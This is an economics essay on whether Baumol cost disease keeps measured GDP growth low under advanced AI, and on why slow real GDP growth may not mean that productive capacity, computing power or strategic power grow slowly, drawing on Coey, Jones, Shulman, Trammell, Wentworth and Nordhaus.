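# Whether a Baumol cap on measured GDP limits AI capability and strategic power

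## The argument that slow sectors cap the effects of AI

The Baumol effect is the tendency of activities with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of spending as other goods become cheap. William Baumol described it in 1967, and economists also call it "cost disease". Farming is the standard example. In 1800 most people worked the land and spent most of their income on food. Farms then became vastly more productive, food became cheap, and since people can eat only so much, they spent what they saved on other things. Farming is now a small part of the economy in rich countries, though those countries produce far more food than they did then. Productivity rose slowly in education and health care, so they became expensive relative to food and manufactured goods and now take a much larger share of spending.

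Whether spending moves like this depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one good can replace another. Two goods with an elasticity above one are substitutes. When one gets cheaper, people switch to it enough that they spend more on it in total. Goods with an elasticity below one are complements, as cars and roads are. People buy more of the cheaper good, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so its share of spending falls. For example, with an elasticity of one half, if a good's relative price drops to a hundredth of what it was, the quantity sold relative to other goods rises tenfold, and spending on it relative to other goods falls to a tenth of its previous level.

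Elasticities of substitution can change. Baumol's best-known example of a slow activity was the string quartet, which cannot play a piece any faster than earlier quartets did. Coey (2025), an essay on arguments from cost disease, points out that recordings have since become a good substitute for live concerts, and that Baumol allowed for this in 1967.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP adjusts that value for price changes, and its growth rate is an average of the growth rates of all goods and services, weighted by their shares of spending. An industry that accounts for 1 percent of spending and doubles its output therefore adds only about one percentage point to growth. As slow sectors take up a larger share of spending, measured growth falls towards their growth rate, and this limit is the Baumol cap.

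### Five steps from child care to world power

Some people use the Baumol cap to argue that AI will change the world gradually, however clever it becomes. The argument has five steps:

1. AI will barely raise productivity in some activities, such as child care or live performance.
2. As other things become cheap, spending shifts towards those activities.
3. The growth of real GDP therefore stays near their slow rate.
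4. Technical capability, productive capacity and power grow only about as fast as real GDP.
5. So AI changes the world slowly and gives nobody overwhelming power.

The last two steps move from the national accounts to AI capability and strategic power. Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems, is one of the things that would have to grow slowly if step 4 were true. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from limited usefulness to far beyond human ability. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. Anyone who accepts all five steps should expect a slow takeoff and little chance of a decisive strategic advantage.

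It is hard to find an author who defends every step of the argument. Coey sets out a version that concludes "we shouldn't expect a meaningfully transformed economy", but he does so to reject it and doesn't attribute it to anyone in particular. Serious academic work does support the first three steps.

### Who holds the first three steps

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built the Baumol effect into a model of automation. In the model, people and machines perform different tasks to produce output, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is less than one. Automating more tasks raises the machines' share of GDP, but adding more machines lowers it by making automated goods cheaper. In one case, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until almost none are left. Growth nevertheless stays steady, and labour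 still earns around two thirds of GDP, because the few remaining human tasks are "essential and yet hard to improve".

A task of this kind is a weak link because it limits the output of the whole, and doing more of the other tasks cannot replace it. The image comes partly from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals stiffened in the cold and leaked. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the automation model, has since made weak links the centre of his account of AI. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) starts from the fact that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electrification, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the long-run rate. Jones thinks AI may well break the pattern. But he expects a large acceleration only after machines have taken over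 the vast majority of the weak links, and he and a co-author have since built a model in which that takes many decades.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports two of Jones's calculations of how much AI could raise output. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would raise total output only modestly. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which the calculation treats as half of all inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent, spread over decades. Jones offers the second figure as an illustration, and it depends on his assumption about how easily tasks replace one another.

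Many of his colleagues seem to be at least as cautious. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman reports that the great majority of economists consider a speed-up on the scale of the Industrial Revolution very unlikely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) He names Baumol arguments as their biggest objection. Objectors differ widely on which activity will be slow. Some point to work that customers want a person to do, such as waiting tables or childcare. Others expect robots to lag behind software, regulators to keep machines out of certain jobs, or managers to keep making decisions that an AI could make better. Land is another proposed limit, since greater intelligence can't create more of it.

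Some low forecasts of AI's economic effects don't rely on the Baumol effect because they assume AI will stall. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, criticizes a widely cited analysis that put AI's contribution to US GDP at about 1 percent over ten years. He argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the analysis in effect froze AI at its 2023 abilities. The five-step argument is more interesting because its conclusion, that the world will change slowly, is supposed to hold however fast AI improves.

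Granting the first three steps concedes a lot. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the objections to explosive growth, which means world output growing by about 30 percent a year or more, and found the Baumol objection weaker than it sounds. Suppose that AI cannot cheaply take over a tenth of all tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If machines supply almost unlimited amounts of everything else and people move to the remaining tasks, output still rises a hundredfold. Shulman makes a similar point from history: farming went through the same process, yet people today are hundreds of times richer than before the Industrial Revolution.

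Neither point rules out slow growth, because a large gain can take a long time. A hundredfold rise over a century is less than 5 percent a year. If the economists are right and measured growth stays low for decades, the remaining question is whether step 4 follows.

### What a low growth rate can mean

GDP can grow slowly in two very different economies. In one, factories and laboratories produce about as much as they did last year. In the other, some industries have multiplied their output many times, but their products have become so cheap that they make up little of GDP. Coey describes the second as "incredible abundance in all products of intelligence".

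He illustrates the mechanism with an economy that produces only houses and code. Builders' productivity never changes, while programmers' productivity rises steadily. Suppose there are 100 workers, each able at the start to produce one unit of either good, and that people want houses and code only in pairs. At first, 50 builders and 50 programmers produce 50 pairs. As programmers improve, fewer are needed to match the builders' output, so workers move into construction. Once programmers are 99 times as productive as they were at the start, one programmer and 99 builders produce 99 pairs. Output keeps approaching 100 pairs without reaching it, so growth slows towards zero.

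In this version, step 4 is true. Programming has improved enormously, but code output has only doubled, because code is useless without a house to go with it.

Strict pairs are an extreme case, with an elasticity of zero. If the elasticity is one half instead, again starting from an even split, making programmers 100 times as productive raises code output about eighteenfold and real GDP a little more than threefold. A second hundredfold improvement raises code output another elevenfold but real GDP by only 19 percent, because code's share of spending is just 9 percent when the improvement begins and falls to 1 percent by the end. Further improvements would add even less to real GDP, while code output would keep growing without limit. Growth slows in both versions, so no one could tell from the growth rate alone whether programming had stopped mattering or had become almost free.

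### Why several writers reject the fourth step

Step 4 is still somewhat plausible. Countries with large economies tend to have large industries and well-equipped armies, and governments pay for their weapons out of national income. For most purposes, GDP has been an adequate proxy for what a country can do. The strict-pairs economy also shows that a slow activity can limit a fast one.

Shulman responds by asking which industries matter for power. He points to what he calls the "core industrial loop" of energy, mining, computers, manufacturing and military hardware. Broadly, these industries make one another's inputs. For example, mines supply metal for machines, machines build chip factories and power stations, and robots operate the mines. Diners may always insist on human waiters, and restaurant meals may come to take a large share of spending, but a mine run by machines can operate without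 waiters.

Binder accepts the Baumol effect, writing that "cost disease is real" and that people may well want other people to go on babysitting and singing. But he argues that physical production can still expand. He declines to convert his growth estimates into GDP because automation on that scale would upend the prices needed for the conversion. A 90% fall in the price of a shell doesn't change its effect on the target, and Binder argues that military power likewise depends on how much gets built rather than on what it costs.

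Erdil and Besiroglu likewise argue that energy use, military strength and chip production could grow explosively even if consumers' preference for human-made services held down world output. Coey is more concerned with living standards than with weapons, but he also thinks the aggregate growth rate is mostly a distraction. He would rather ask which sectors AI will affect and how much each of them matters to people's lives.

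Jones does not defend step 4 either, though readers could easily think he does. In the slides for a lecture on his essay, he concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly", and he expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links may make some dangers arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm.

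The case against step 4 is weaker for less capable AI. Shulman, Binder, and Erdil and Besiroglu mostly have in mind AI that can do nearly everything people do, including controlling robots, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. With less capable AI, some of the slow tasks would be part of the industrial loop. Shulman takes seriously the worry that processes that need calendar time could limit growth even with very capable AI. If every new factory had to wait for a crystal to grow or a long experiment to finish, extra intelligence and robots might not help much. He has found no good example of a process that would stop fast growth, and he invites people to propose one.

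Much therefore depends on whether production needs what the slow sector supplies. A shortage of nannies makes child care expensive and slows real GDP growth, but it doesn't slow an automated robot factory, which buys no child care. A shortage of electricians or transformers would slow the factory. Productive capacity would then grow slowly, much as step 4 predicts, but the cause would be a missing input, which could limit the factory even in a year when real GDP was growing fast.

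## What real GDP records when one industry grows explosively

The growth of real GDP, as an average weighted by shares of spending, can be written as a sum. With g for the growth rate of a good's output and s for its share of spending,

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

Each good's share of nominal GDP changes as prices change. If a good's share shrinks fast enough, its contribution to real GDP growth approaches zero even while its output rises without limit.

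### Houses and code in numbers

Coey's economy of houses and code shows how far this can go. As before, 100 workers start evenly split between building and programming, with each good taking half of spending, and the elasticity of substitution is one half. This time programmers gradually become 1,000 times as productive, while builders' productivity stays the same.

The price of code falls to a thousandth of its old level relative to houses. With an elasticity of one half, the amount of code people buy per house rises by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or about 32. People used to spend a dollar on code for every dollar they spent on houses. Now they spend about three cents, so code's share of all spending drops from half to about 3 percent. Employment shifts in the same proportion, leaving about 3 programmers and 97 builders. Those 3 programmers write about 61 times as much code as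 the original 50 did, and the builders put up 1.9 times as many houses as before.

For the same quantities of houses and code, measured growth in real GDP depends on the prices statisticians use to add them together. At first-year prices, when a unit of code cost as much as a house, output has risen 32-fold. At final-year prices, code is almost worthless and output has only doubled. A chained index, which updates its prices every period, shows a 3.8-fold rise. The table shows everything except code's share of spending as a multiple of its first-year value.

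| Programmers' productivity | Code output | Houses built | Code's share of spending | Real GDP, first-year prices | Real GDP, last-year prices | Real GDP, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 24% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 1.9 | 3% | 32 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.0 | just under 4 |

The chained index never exceeds 4, however much programming improves. The first tenfold improvement raises it by 131 percent, the second by 43 percent, the third by 14 percent, the fourth by 4 percent and the fifth by about 1 percent. Each gain is roughly a third of the one before because code's share of spending keeps shrinking, and gains that shrink this fast add up to a finite total.

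The ceiling depends on code's initial share of spending. With an elasticity of one half, it is the square of one divided by the share of spending on houses in the first year. If code had started with a tenth of spending, even infinitely productive programmers would have raised chained GDP by only 23 percent. If it had started with 2 percent, roughly the share of software in the US economy, the limit would have been 4 percent. The ceiling also requires an elasticity below one. At exactly one, code would keep its half of spending forever, the thousandfold improvement would raise chained GDP 32-fold, and further improvements would keep raising it without limit.

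### Which year's prices

The United States used to calculate real GDP at the prices of a fixed base year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, explained in 1997 that the goods whose output grows fastest tend to be the ones getting cheaper, so growth looks high at old prices and drops whenever statisticians move the base year forward. The problem became hard to ignore once computer prices collapsed. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002), the US economy was growing 6.6 percent a year by 1998 when measured at 1992 prices, well above the chain-weighted rate.

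By then the official figures no longer used fixed prices. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) describes the method that the Department of Commerce adopted in 1996, which is based on Irving Fisher's formula. Statisticians calculate each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, take the geometric mean of the two, and multiply the yearly results together. The yearly updating matters because applying Fisher's formula to houses and code in one step, from the first year to the last, would give 8-fold growth, more than twice the chained figure.

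John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks these methods hide most of what technology has done. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), he notes that US real GDP has risen about sixfold since 1960, yet he guesses that a laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times an average income in 1960, if anyone could have made one at all. He then imagines an economy that produces equal amounts of apples and brass. The price of brass falls by 90 percent and its output rises fivefold, while apples stay the same. Real GDP triples at the old prices but rises by only 36 percent at the new ones. He concludes that "real GDP growth mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized". He thinks the smoothness of past growth is almost no evidence that an AI takeoff would be smooth, because statisticians would recalculate everything at post-jump prices.

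This is right for real GDP at recent prices. In the houses-and-code economy, that measure doubles, as does the number of houses. But official US figures are chained, as Wentworth acknowledges, and a chained index gives code's growth more weight while code is still expensive. If programmers became 1,000 times as productive between one year and the next, Fisher's formula would measure the whole jump in a single step. Chained GDP would rise about eightfold in that year, so the curve would not be smooth. The jump would be hard to see only if the affected goods made up a small part of spending beforehand. Wentworth concedes part of this, namely that fast growth in one sector raises chained GDP for a few years, until prices have fallen far enough.

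As a remedy, Wentworth suggests valuing future output at today's prices to judge how strange the future will look to people alive now, just as valuing today's output at 1960 prices gives some idea of how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. The economist Philip Trammell disagrees. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Output at today's prices would increase enormously, but the result would be "a weird world of free orange juice". He has answered Wentworth directly with a similar case, in which somebody finds a cheap way to make caviar and then builds a car that runs on it.

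Using old prices is a problem because it values every unit at what people paid when there were very few. Readers raised this in the discussion of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, where one pointed out that people used transistors in 1960 to plan moon missions and run banks, while many of today's are used to play videos. Wentworth accepted that extra units are worth less, but replied that no single price along the way is obviously correct. In the houses-and-code economy, the 32-fold figure comes from pricing all 3,000 units of code as if they were as scarce as the original 50.

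### What the chained figure means to consumers

Coey's essay uses the chained measure. He compares its near-zero growth in the houses-and-code economy with artificial light, where William Nordhaus found enormous improvements that mostly don't show up in GDP. Coey also considers the reply that the level of the index might still track how well off people are, even if its growth rate ends up at zero, because the level contains all the earlier growth. He finds that more reasonable, but it holds only if preferences are homothetic.

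Preferences are homothetic if, at the same prices, people with more money buy everything in the same proportions. These consumers' preferences for houses and code are homothetic, so the 3.8 has an exact meaning: they would be equally happy with 61 times as much code and 1.9 times as many houses, or with 3.8 times as much of both. The figure is low because so much extra code is worth little to people who are short of houses, not because of a measurement error.

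Real preferences aren't homothetic. A starving person spends nearly all their income on food, while a rich person spends very little of theirs on it. For the index to work well, everyone would also need to have the same, unchanging tastes.

### An index that depends on the route

Trammell goes further than Coey. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, he said that "real GDP is not a quantity". He asks listeners to imagine two histories of the United States that start the same in 1950 and match atom for atom in 2025, but in one the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Since a good's weight depends on its share of spending at the time it grows, the order of events affects total growth. Unless preferences are homothetic, stable and the same for everybody, measured growth over the 75 years could be any number, depending on what happened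 in between, even with perfect measurement.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give a simpler case. (Jones is the Stanford economist whose work on weak links supports the Baumol cap.) An economy produces only food, and farming productivity grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, where productivity grows by 1 percent a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from food, so as it becomes plentiful they spend a growing share of their money on music. Real GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. People are better off with quartets, yet real GDP would eventually be far higher if nobody had invented them.

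In his own essay, Trammell extends the example by having the quartets disappear again. Real GDP can only fall when they do. The economy then has a lower real GDP than if nobody had ever played a note, even though it has exactly as much food.

A loop can also push the index upwards. Wentworth's satirical post *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* describes an economy with two goods, in which people buy ten units of the cheap good and one unit of a good that costs ten times as much. The next year they buy one cheap unit and ten expensive ones, which raises real GDP fivefold. Then the two prices swap, people switch to the good that is now expensive, and real GDP rises another fivefold. When the prices swap back, prices and quantities are the same as in the first year, but the chained index is 25 times higher. The older method, which values output at fixed prices, lacks this drawback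 because real GDP would return to its starting value. A reader objected that traders would flatten the cycle by stockpiling each good while it was cheap and selling it when it was expensive, so we should not expect swings like this in official statistics.

Trammell's interviewer, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, objected to the phrase "not a quantity". He said physicists call the work done on an object a quantity even though it depends on the path the object took. He is probably right about the word, but productive capacity depends on the present state of an economy. The number of drones a country can build next month depends on the factories, materials and skills it has now, regardless of the order in which it acquired them. If two countries that are identical today can have different growth records since 1950, those records can't measure what the countries are able to make.

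### Explosive growth in every good

The Baumol effect normally requires an activity whose growth stays slow. Trammell has a model with no such activity, in which production of every good eventually becomes infinite while real GDP grows at a constant exponential rate.

The model has an endless line of goods, each with a date on which it becomes free. Productivity in making a good equals one divided by the time left until that date, so it grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite when the date arrives. Satisfaction from each good has a fixed maximum, however much people consume. People take unlimited amounts of the goods that are already free and spend all their money on goods that will become free within the next period.

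Spending shifts to other goods just fast enough to keep real GDP growth from exploding. A good with half a period left grows at a rate of 2.9 per period, and its weight in GDP is 1.4 times the average among goods that people pay for. A good with a hundredth of a period left grows at a rate of 22, but its weight is only 0.18 times the average. Growth rate times relative weight comes to 4 for these and all other goods that people pay for, so real GDP grows at a rate of 4 per period forever. If a period lasts a century, that is 4 percent a year.

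Trammell suggests books as a rough real-world case. Anyone can open unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, and readers spend their money on new books instead. Horii (2024) reaches a related result in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*. In his model a constant number of new goods appears each year, and measured growth can stay positive even though the quantity, quality and variety of goods don't grow exponentially.

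These two models show what is possible but are not forecasts. Trammell told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" if this mechanism kept growth as low as it is now indefinitely. In his essay, he calls growth rates millions of times higher than today's a natural central case if machines do everything. He still gives even odds that measured growth will never exceed about ten times its present rate, partly because some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, might come to dominate spending. Neither technological progress nor measured growth reliably indicates the other, so slow real GDP growth would be poor evidence that machines had stopped improving.

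### What the index is good for

Real GDP still works well for most everyday comparisons. Trammell trusts it for comparing countries in the same year, good and bad years in one country, and one century with another. In each case, higher real GDP usually goes with greater prosperity. The association weakens across possible futures with different technologies, which AI forecasts have to compare.

A contributor to the discussion of Wentworth's essay explained why the index works better over short periods. A price reflects how much buyers value one more unit of a good, so multiplying small changes in quantity by prices gives a good estimate of what those changes are worth. When the changes are large, neither the old prices nor the new ones apply throughout. Chaining many small steps together fully solves this problem only under the restrictive conditions on preferences.

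A better measure of welfare is hard to build. Trammell and Jones try to infer welfare from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Using their preferred figures, they estimate that lifetime welfare in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling in conventional calculations. But if the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the same method implies that welfare fell by more than half.

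Real GDP measures productive capacity less well than it measures welfare. If the government of the houses-and-code economy orders all 100 workers to write code after the thousandfold improvement, they produce 1,000 times as much code as they could have in the first year. If it orders them all to build houses, they build exactly as many as they could have in the first year. The chained figure of 3.8 describes neither result, because it is based on the mix of goods that consumers chose. An army's gain from the improvement would therefore range from nothing, if it wanted only barracks, to a thousandfold increase, if it wanted only code.

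In Trammell and Jones's version of the string quartet example, workers produce both food and music. If the musicians returned to farming, their economy would grow as much food as one without quartets. It can produce everything the other economy can, plus music, yet its real GDP is lower. Trammell and Jones therefore reject the suggestion that GDP might still measure production when it fails to measure welfare.

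The thousandfold gain in code does depend on programmers being able to work without any new houses.

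## Why computing stayed a small share of GDP

Computing has improved far more than code did in Coey's imaginary economy. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated that by 2006 computers were about 2 trillion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, the largest recorded gain for any good or service. Yet computing makes up only a few percent of the US economy, and average income has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Jones and Shulman draw very different lessons from this.

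### From clerks to computers

No single test suits both a clerk with a pencil and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several tests in sequence. He defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated mechanical calculators by how fast they added, since almost no commercial machine before the Second World War did anything else. For computers from the war until about 1975, he used a formula that combines memory, word length and the time needed for calculation, input and output. For later machines, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. By 2000 these included playing chess, compressing files and simulating particle physics.

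Splicing different tests together to measure a trillionfold change in computing power could let errors build up. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by direct comparison, and 410 billion times according to the spliced series. Estimates for machines built before 1945 are rougher and differ by as much as a factor of three.

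Between 1850 and 2006, computing power rose about 2 trillion-fold, while the price of a calculation fell 7 trillion-fold relative to other goods and 73 trillion-fold relative to wages. Little of this happened before the Second World War, when the best calculators in general use were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. From about 1945, performance per dollar improved by an average of 45 percent a year. Around 1950, Americans had roughly one clerk's worth of machine calculation for each hour they worked, and by 2005 they had about a trillion times as much.

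### A few percent of the economy

Jones charts the income that information technology earns as a share of US value added. An industry's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other industries, and the total for all industries is GDP. Since 1985 the share has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent. In earlier slides for a 2025 Hoover Institution talk, he put it lower, between 2 and 3.2 percent. In both, he explains the small share by saying that computers are everywhere, but their falling prices outweigh their growing numbers.

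Nordhaus found that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. Because the share was so small at first, the large early improvements in computing could hardly affect the whole economy. He also thought that the value of an extra calculation had probably fallen about as fast as its price.

Even a small industry can noticeably affect national productivity growth. *Progress of computing* (2023) cites estimates that productivity growth in Britain's information and communication sector more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019. The sector still had the fastest productivity growth, but it was also one of the biggest contributors to the economy-wide slowdown.

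Surprisingly, computing's share of GDP didn't collapse as prices fell. In Nordhaus's data, the typical cost of a unit of computing power dropped about 345,000-fold between the 1980s and the early 2000s. With an elasticity of one half and no new uses for computers, spending on computing relative to everything else would have fallen by a factor of nearly 600. A share of 3 percent would have become 0.005 percent. Part of the difference arises because buyers pay for more than calculation. In one Dell machine from 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price, and the other parts probably got cheaper more slowly. But new uses must also have mattered a great deal. Businesses first bought computers to add up ledgers, and later for email, medical scans and much else.

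Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that new uses mattered for machines in general. They estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any more tasks, about 87 percent of the growth in US business productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure is preliminary, and it rests on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement."

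### What unlimited software would add

Jones puts software at 2 percent of GDP and concludes that an infinite supply of it would make people "just 2% richer". The result follows from the formula that he and Tonetti use to combine tasks. With Y for total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on for the output of each task, and e for the elasticity of substitution,

Y^(−k) = Y₁^(−k) + Y₂^(−k) + …, where k = (1 − e)/e.

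When e is below one, k is positive, so a task's term in the sum shrinks as its output grows. A task's share of GDP equals its term divided by the whole sum. If software has share s, unlimited software reduces its term to zero and leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−e/(1−e)).

With an elasticity of substitution of one half, making a sector infinitely productive multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), where s is the sector's initial share of GDP. For software, with a share of 2 percent, this is 1/0.98, a gain of 2.04 percent. An economy with this elasticity resembles a firm whose projects go through one stage after another. If the software stage takes 2 hours out of 100, making it instantaneous cuts each project to 98 hours, and the firm completes about 2 percent more projects a year.

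If the programmers, who now have nothing to do, are equally useful in the other stages and the firm moves them there, it gains roughly another 2 percent. In general, moving the freed workers and equipment changes the exponent to −1/(1−e), which raises the total gain to 4.1 percent when e is one half. The ceiling was 4 percent in the houses-and-code economy when code started with 2 percent of spending because programmers there could become builders.

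The gain depends heavily on the elasticity. The last column of the table applies Jones's version of the formula to an unlimited supply of cognitive labour. This version assumes that nobody changes jobs, and cognitive labour is counted as half of all inputs.

| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software | Gain if programmers also move to other work | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|---|
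| 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 8.4% | 10.6% | 1,500% |

Jones's two figures seem to rest on different assumptions about the elasticity. The formula gives the 19 percent that Conversable Economist reports from his essay when the elasticity is 0.2, and his 2 percent for software when it is 0.5. At 0.5, free cognitive labour would double output.

The calculation also holds fixed the tasks that software does. Balsinde (2026), summarizing a seminar on Jones and Tonetti's model, describes the 2 percent as the gain from infinite productivity in "current software tasks". If software took over work that people do now, s would be larger, and the gain could be much larger.

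### Nordhaus looks for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) searched US data for signs that computers were about to speed up growth. He defined the singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. In his model, growth accelerates only if the elasticity of substitution between information and other goods or inputs is above one.

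He ran seven tests, and five showed no sign of a singularity. One of the five covered consumer spending. Between 1929 and 2012, goods that became cheaper tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as the Baumol effect predicts, but this slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Computers were an exception, as their share of consumption in the decade after 2000 grew about as fast as an elasticity of 1.25 would imply. The other four tests measured productivity growth, wages, capital goods prices and capital per unit of output, and none showed the acceleration he was looking for.

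The remaining two tests were positive. Capital's share of national income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and information capital made up a growing share of all capital. Extending those trends, Nordhaus put the singularity about a hundred years away or more. The growth in information capital's share came from software and other intellectual property, while computers and other information-processing equipment fell from 4.5 percent of private capital in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012.

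Some people in Silicon Valley thought the official figures were missing a productivity boom because so many digital services are free. Nordhaus roughly estimated that the time people spend online for personal purposes is worth about 0.7 percent of GDP to them. Leaving out that value would have lowered measured productivity growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year since 1995, far too little to hide an acceleration.

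These tests are better at describing the past than at giving early warning. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth takes about 70 years to exceed the range of his chart. An economy on that path could look ordinary for decades. His data end around 2013 and reflect how well computers replaced other inputs when there were many tasks they couldn't do. Jones and Tonetti point out that the elasticity between capital and labour changes once machines can take over new tasks, so a low estimate from the past may not hold for more capable AI.

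### Weak links, or too few tasks?

Jones thinks the history of computing shows how much weak links matter. People have about 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the early 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but Jones observes that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He gives radiologists as another example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

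Shulman, in the 80,000 Hours interview, explains the same record differently. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic very early because human brains are badly suited to it. The people who did calculations for a living lost their jobs. But the economy needed only so much arithmetic, and a billion times as much wasn't worth a billion times those people's wages, because other kinds of work hadn't grown to match. When a country's population doubles, by contrast, it has twice as many people for every kind of work, and output roughly doubles once it has built the extra capital.

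Shulman adds that until recently, the world's computers did very little computation compared with human brains. An H100, an Nvidia chip that cost tens of thousands of dollars, may do about as much computation as one brain. Adding 10 million of them a year to a world of 8 billion people would raise total computation by about an eighth of a percent. Earlier computers were closer to the brains of ants or flukeworms, so he isn't surprised that doubling their number didn't double the economy.

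He estimates that each doubling of compute has historically brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. At that rate, a 100-million-fold increase in compute raises revenue only about fortyfold, and some of that would have come anyway as the economy grew. If AI learns to do most of what people do, he expects that fraction to rise to one or more. He gave the one-fifth figure in conversation without a source, so it is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

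Both accounts of the past can be true. Extra calculation lost its value because computers couldn't do the rest of the work and people still had to. But as AI learns to do more of that work, Jones expects the remaining human tasks to hold growth back for a long time, while Shulman expects computers to become more like extra people.

How much revenue grows with compute can help show whether Jones or Shulman is right. If AI takes over many new tasks and each doubling of compute still brings only a fifth of a doubling in revenue, Jones's view will look much stronger. If revenue comes closer to doubling each time compute does, Shulman's will. The revenue counted has to come from people who use AI, because the AI investment of 2026 increases chip makers' sales before anyone knows how much the chips will earn.

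Wages are another test of whether the tasks left to people are still scarce. In Jones's account, automating three quarters of a job can raise pay for the people who do the rest, as with radiologists, while automating all of it lowers pay, as he expects for Uber drivers. If pay rose across many heavily automated occupations, that would mean the remaining tasks were still scarce. If pay fell in one occupation after another while output rose, machines would probably be taking over those tasks too.

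The growth rate will be less helpful for some time. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, which continues the historical pattern of automation, growth is only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In their faster one, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, and incomes become infinite around 2060. A flat IT share wouldn't be conclusive either, because new uses for computers raise the share while falling prices lower it.

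### Guns, bombs and weather forecasts

Under either explanation, computing is still a counterexample to step 4 of the argument for a gradual transition, the claim that technical capability grows only about as fast as real GDP. Computing power per hour worked grew about a trillionfold while the economy grew at its usual pace. A defender of step 4 could reply that nobody cares about calculations per second as a capability, and that what people can do with them has grown much more slowly.

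Computers mattered to armies and scientists early on. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first electronic automatic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Nordhaus lists such calculations, along with the design of atomic weapons and weather forecasting, among the first uses of computers beyond accounting. The typical machine of the 1940s in his data was about 1,700 times as fast as a person, so it could do a clerk's working year of arithmetic in little more than an hour. When the Second World War ended, computers, software and office equipment together made up about a thousandth of the United States' capital, but that share does not measure how useful computers were for work such as producing accurate firing tables.

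Forecasters got much less out of each additional calculation. Weather is chaotic, and Shulman notes that predicting local weather a few days further ahead takes exponentially more computing power. He guesses that even an economy a trillion times larger might extend these forecasts by only a week or so. The defender of step 4 is right that computing power can grow much faster than what people achieve with it, but how much forecasts improve doesn't depend on computing's share of GDP.

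Nordhaus doesn't estimate how much computers improved artillery or atomic bombs. Bomb designers needed the calculations, but they also needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and more calculation couldn't replace that material.

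## When a slow sector can hold back a fast one

A slow sector can hold back a fast one when it supplies an input the fast one can't replace. Plutonium and string quartets may both become expensive as other goods get cheaper. But bomb designers in the 1940s could not make up for missing plutonium with more calculation, while they could easily have managed without string quartets.

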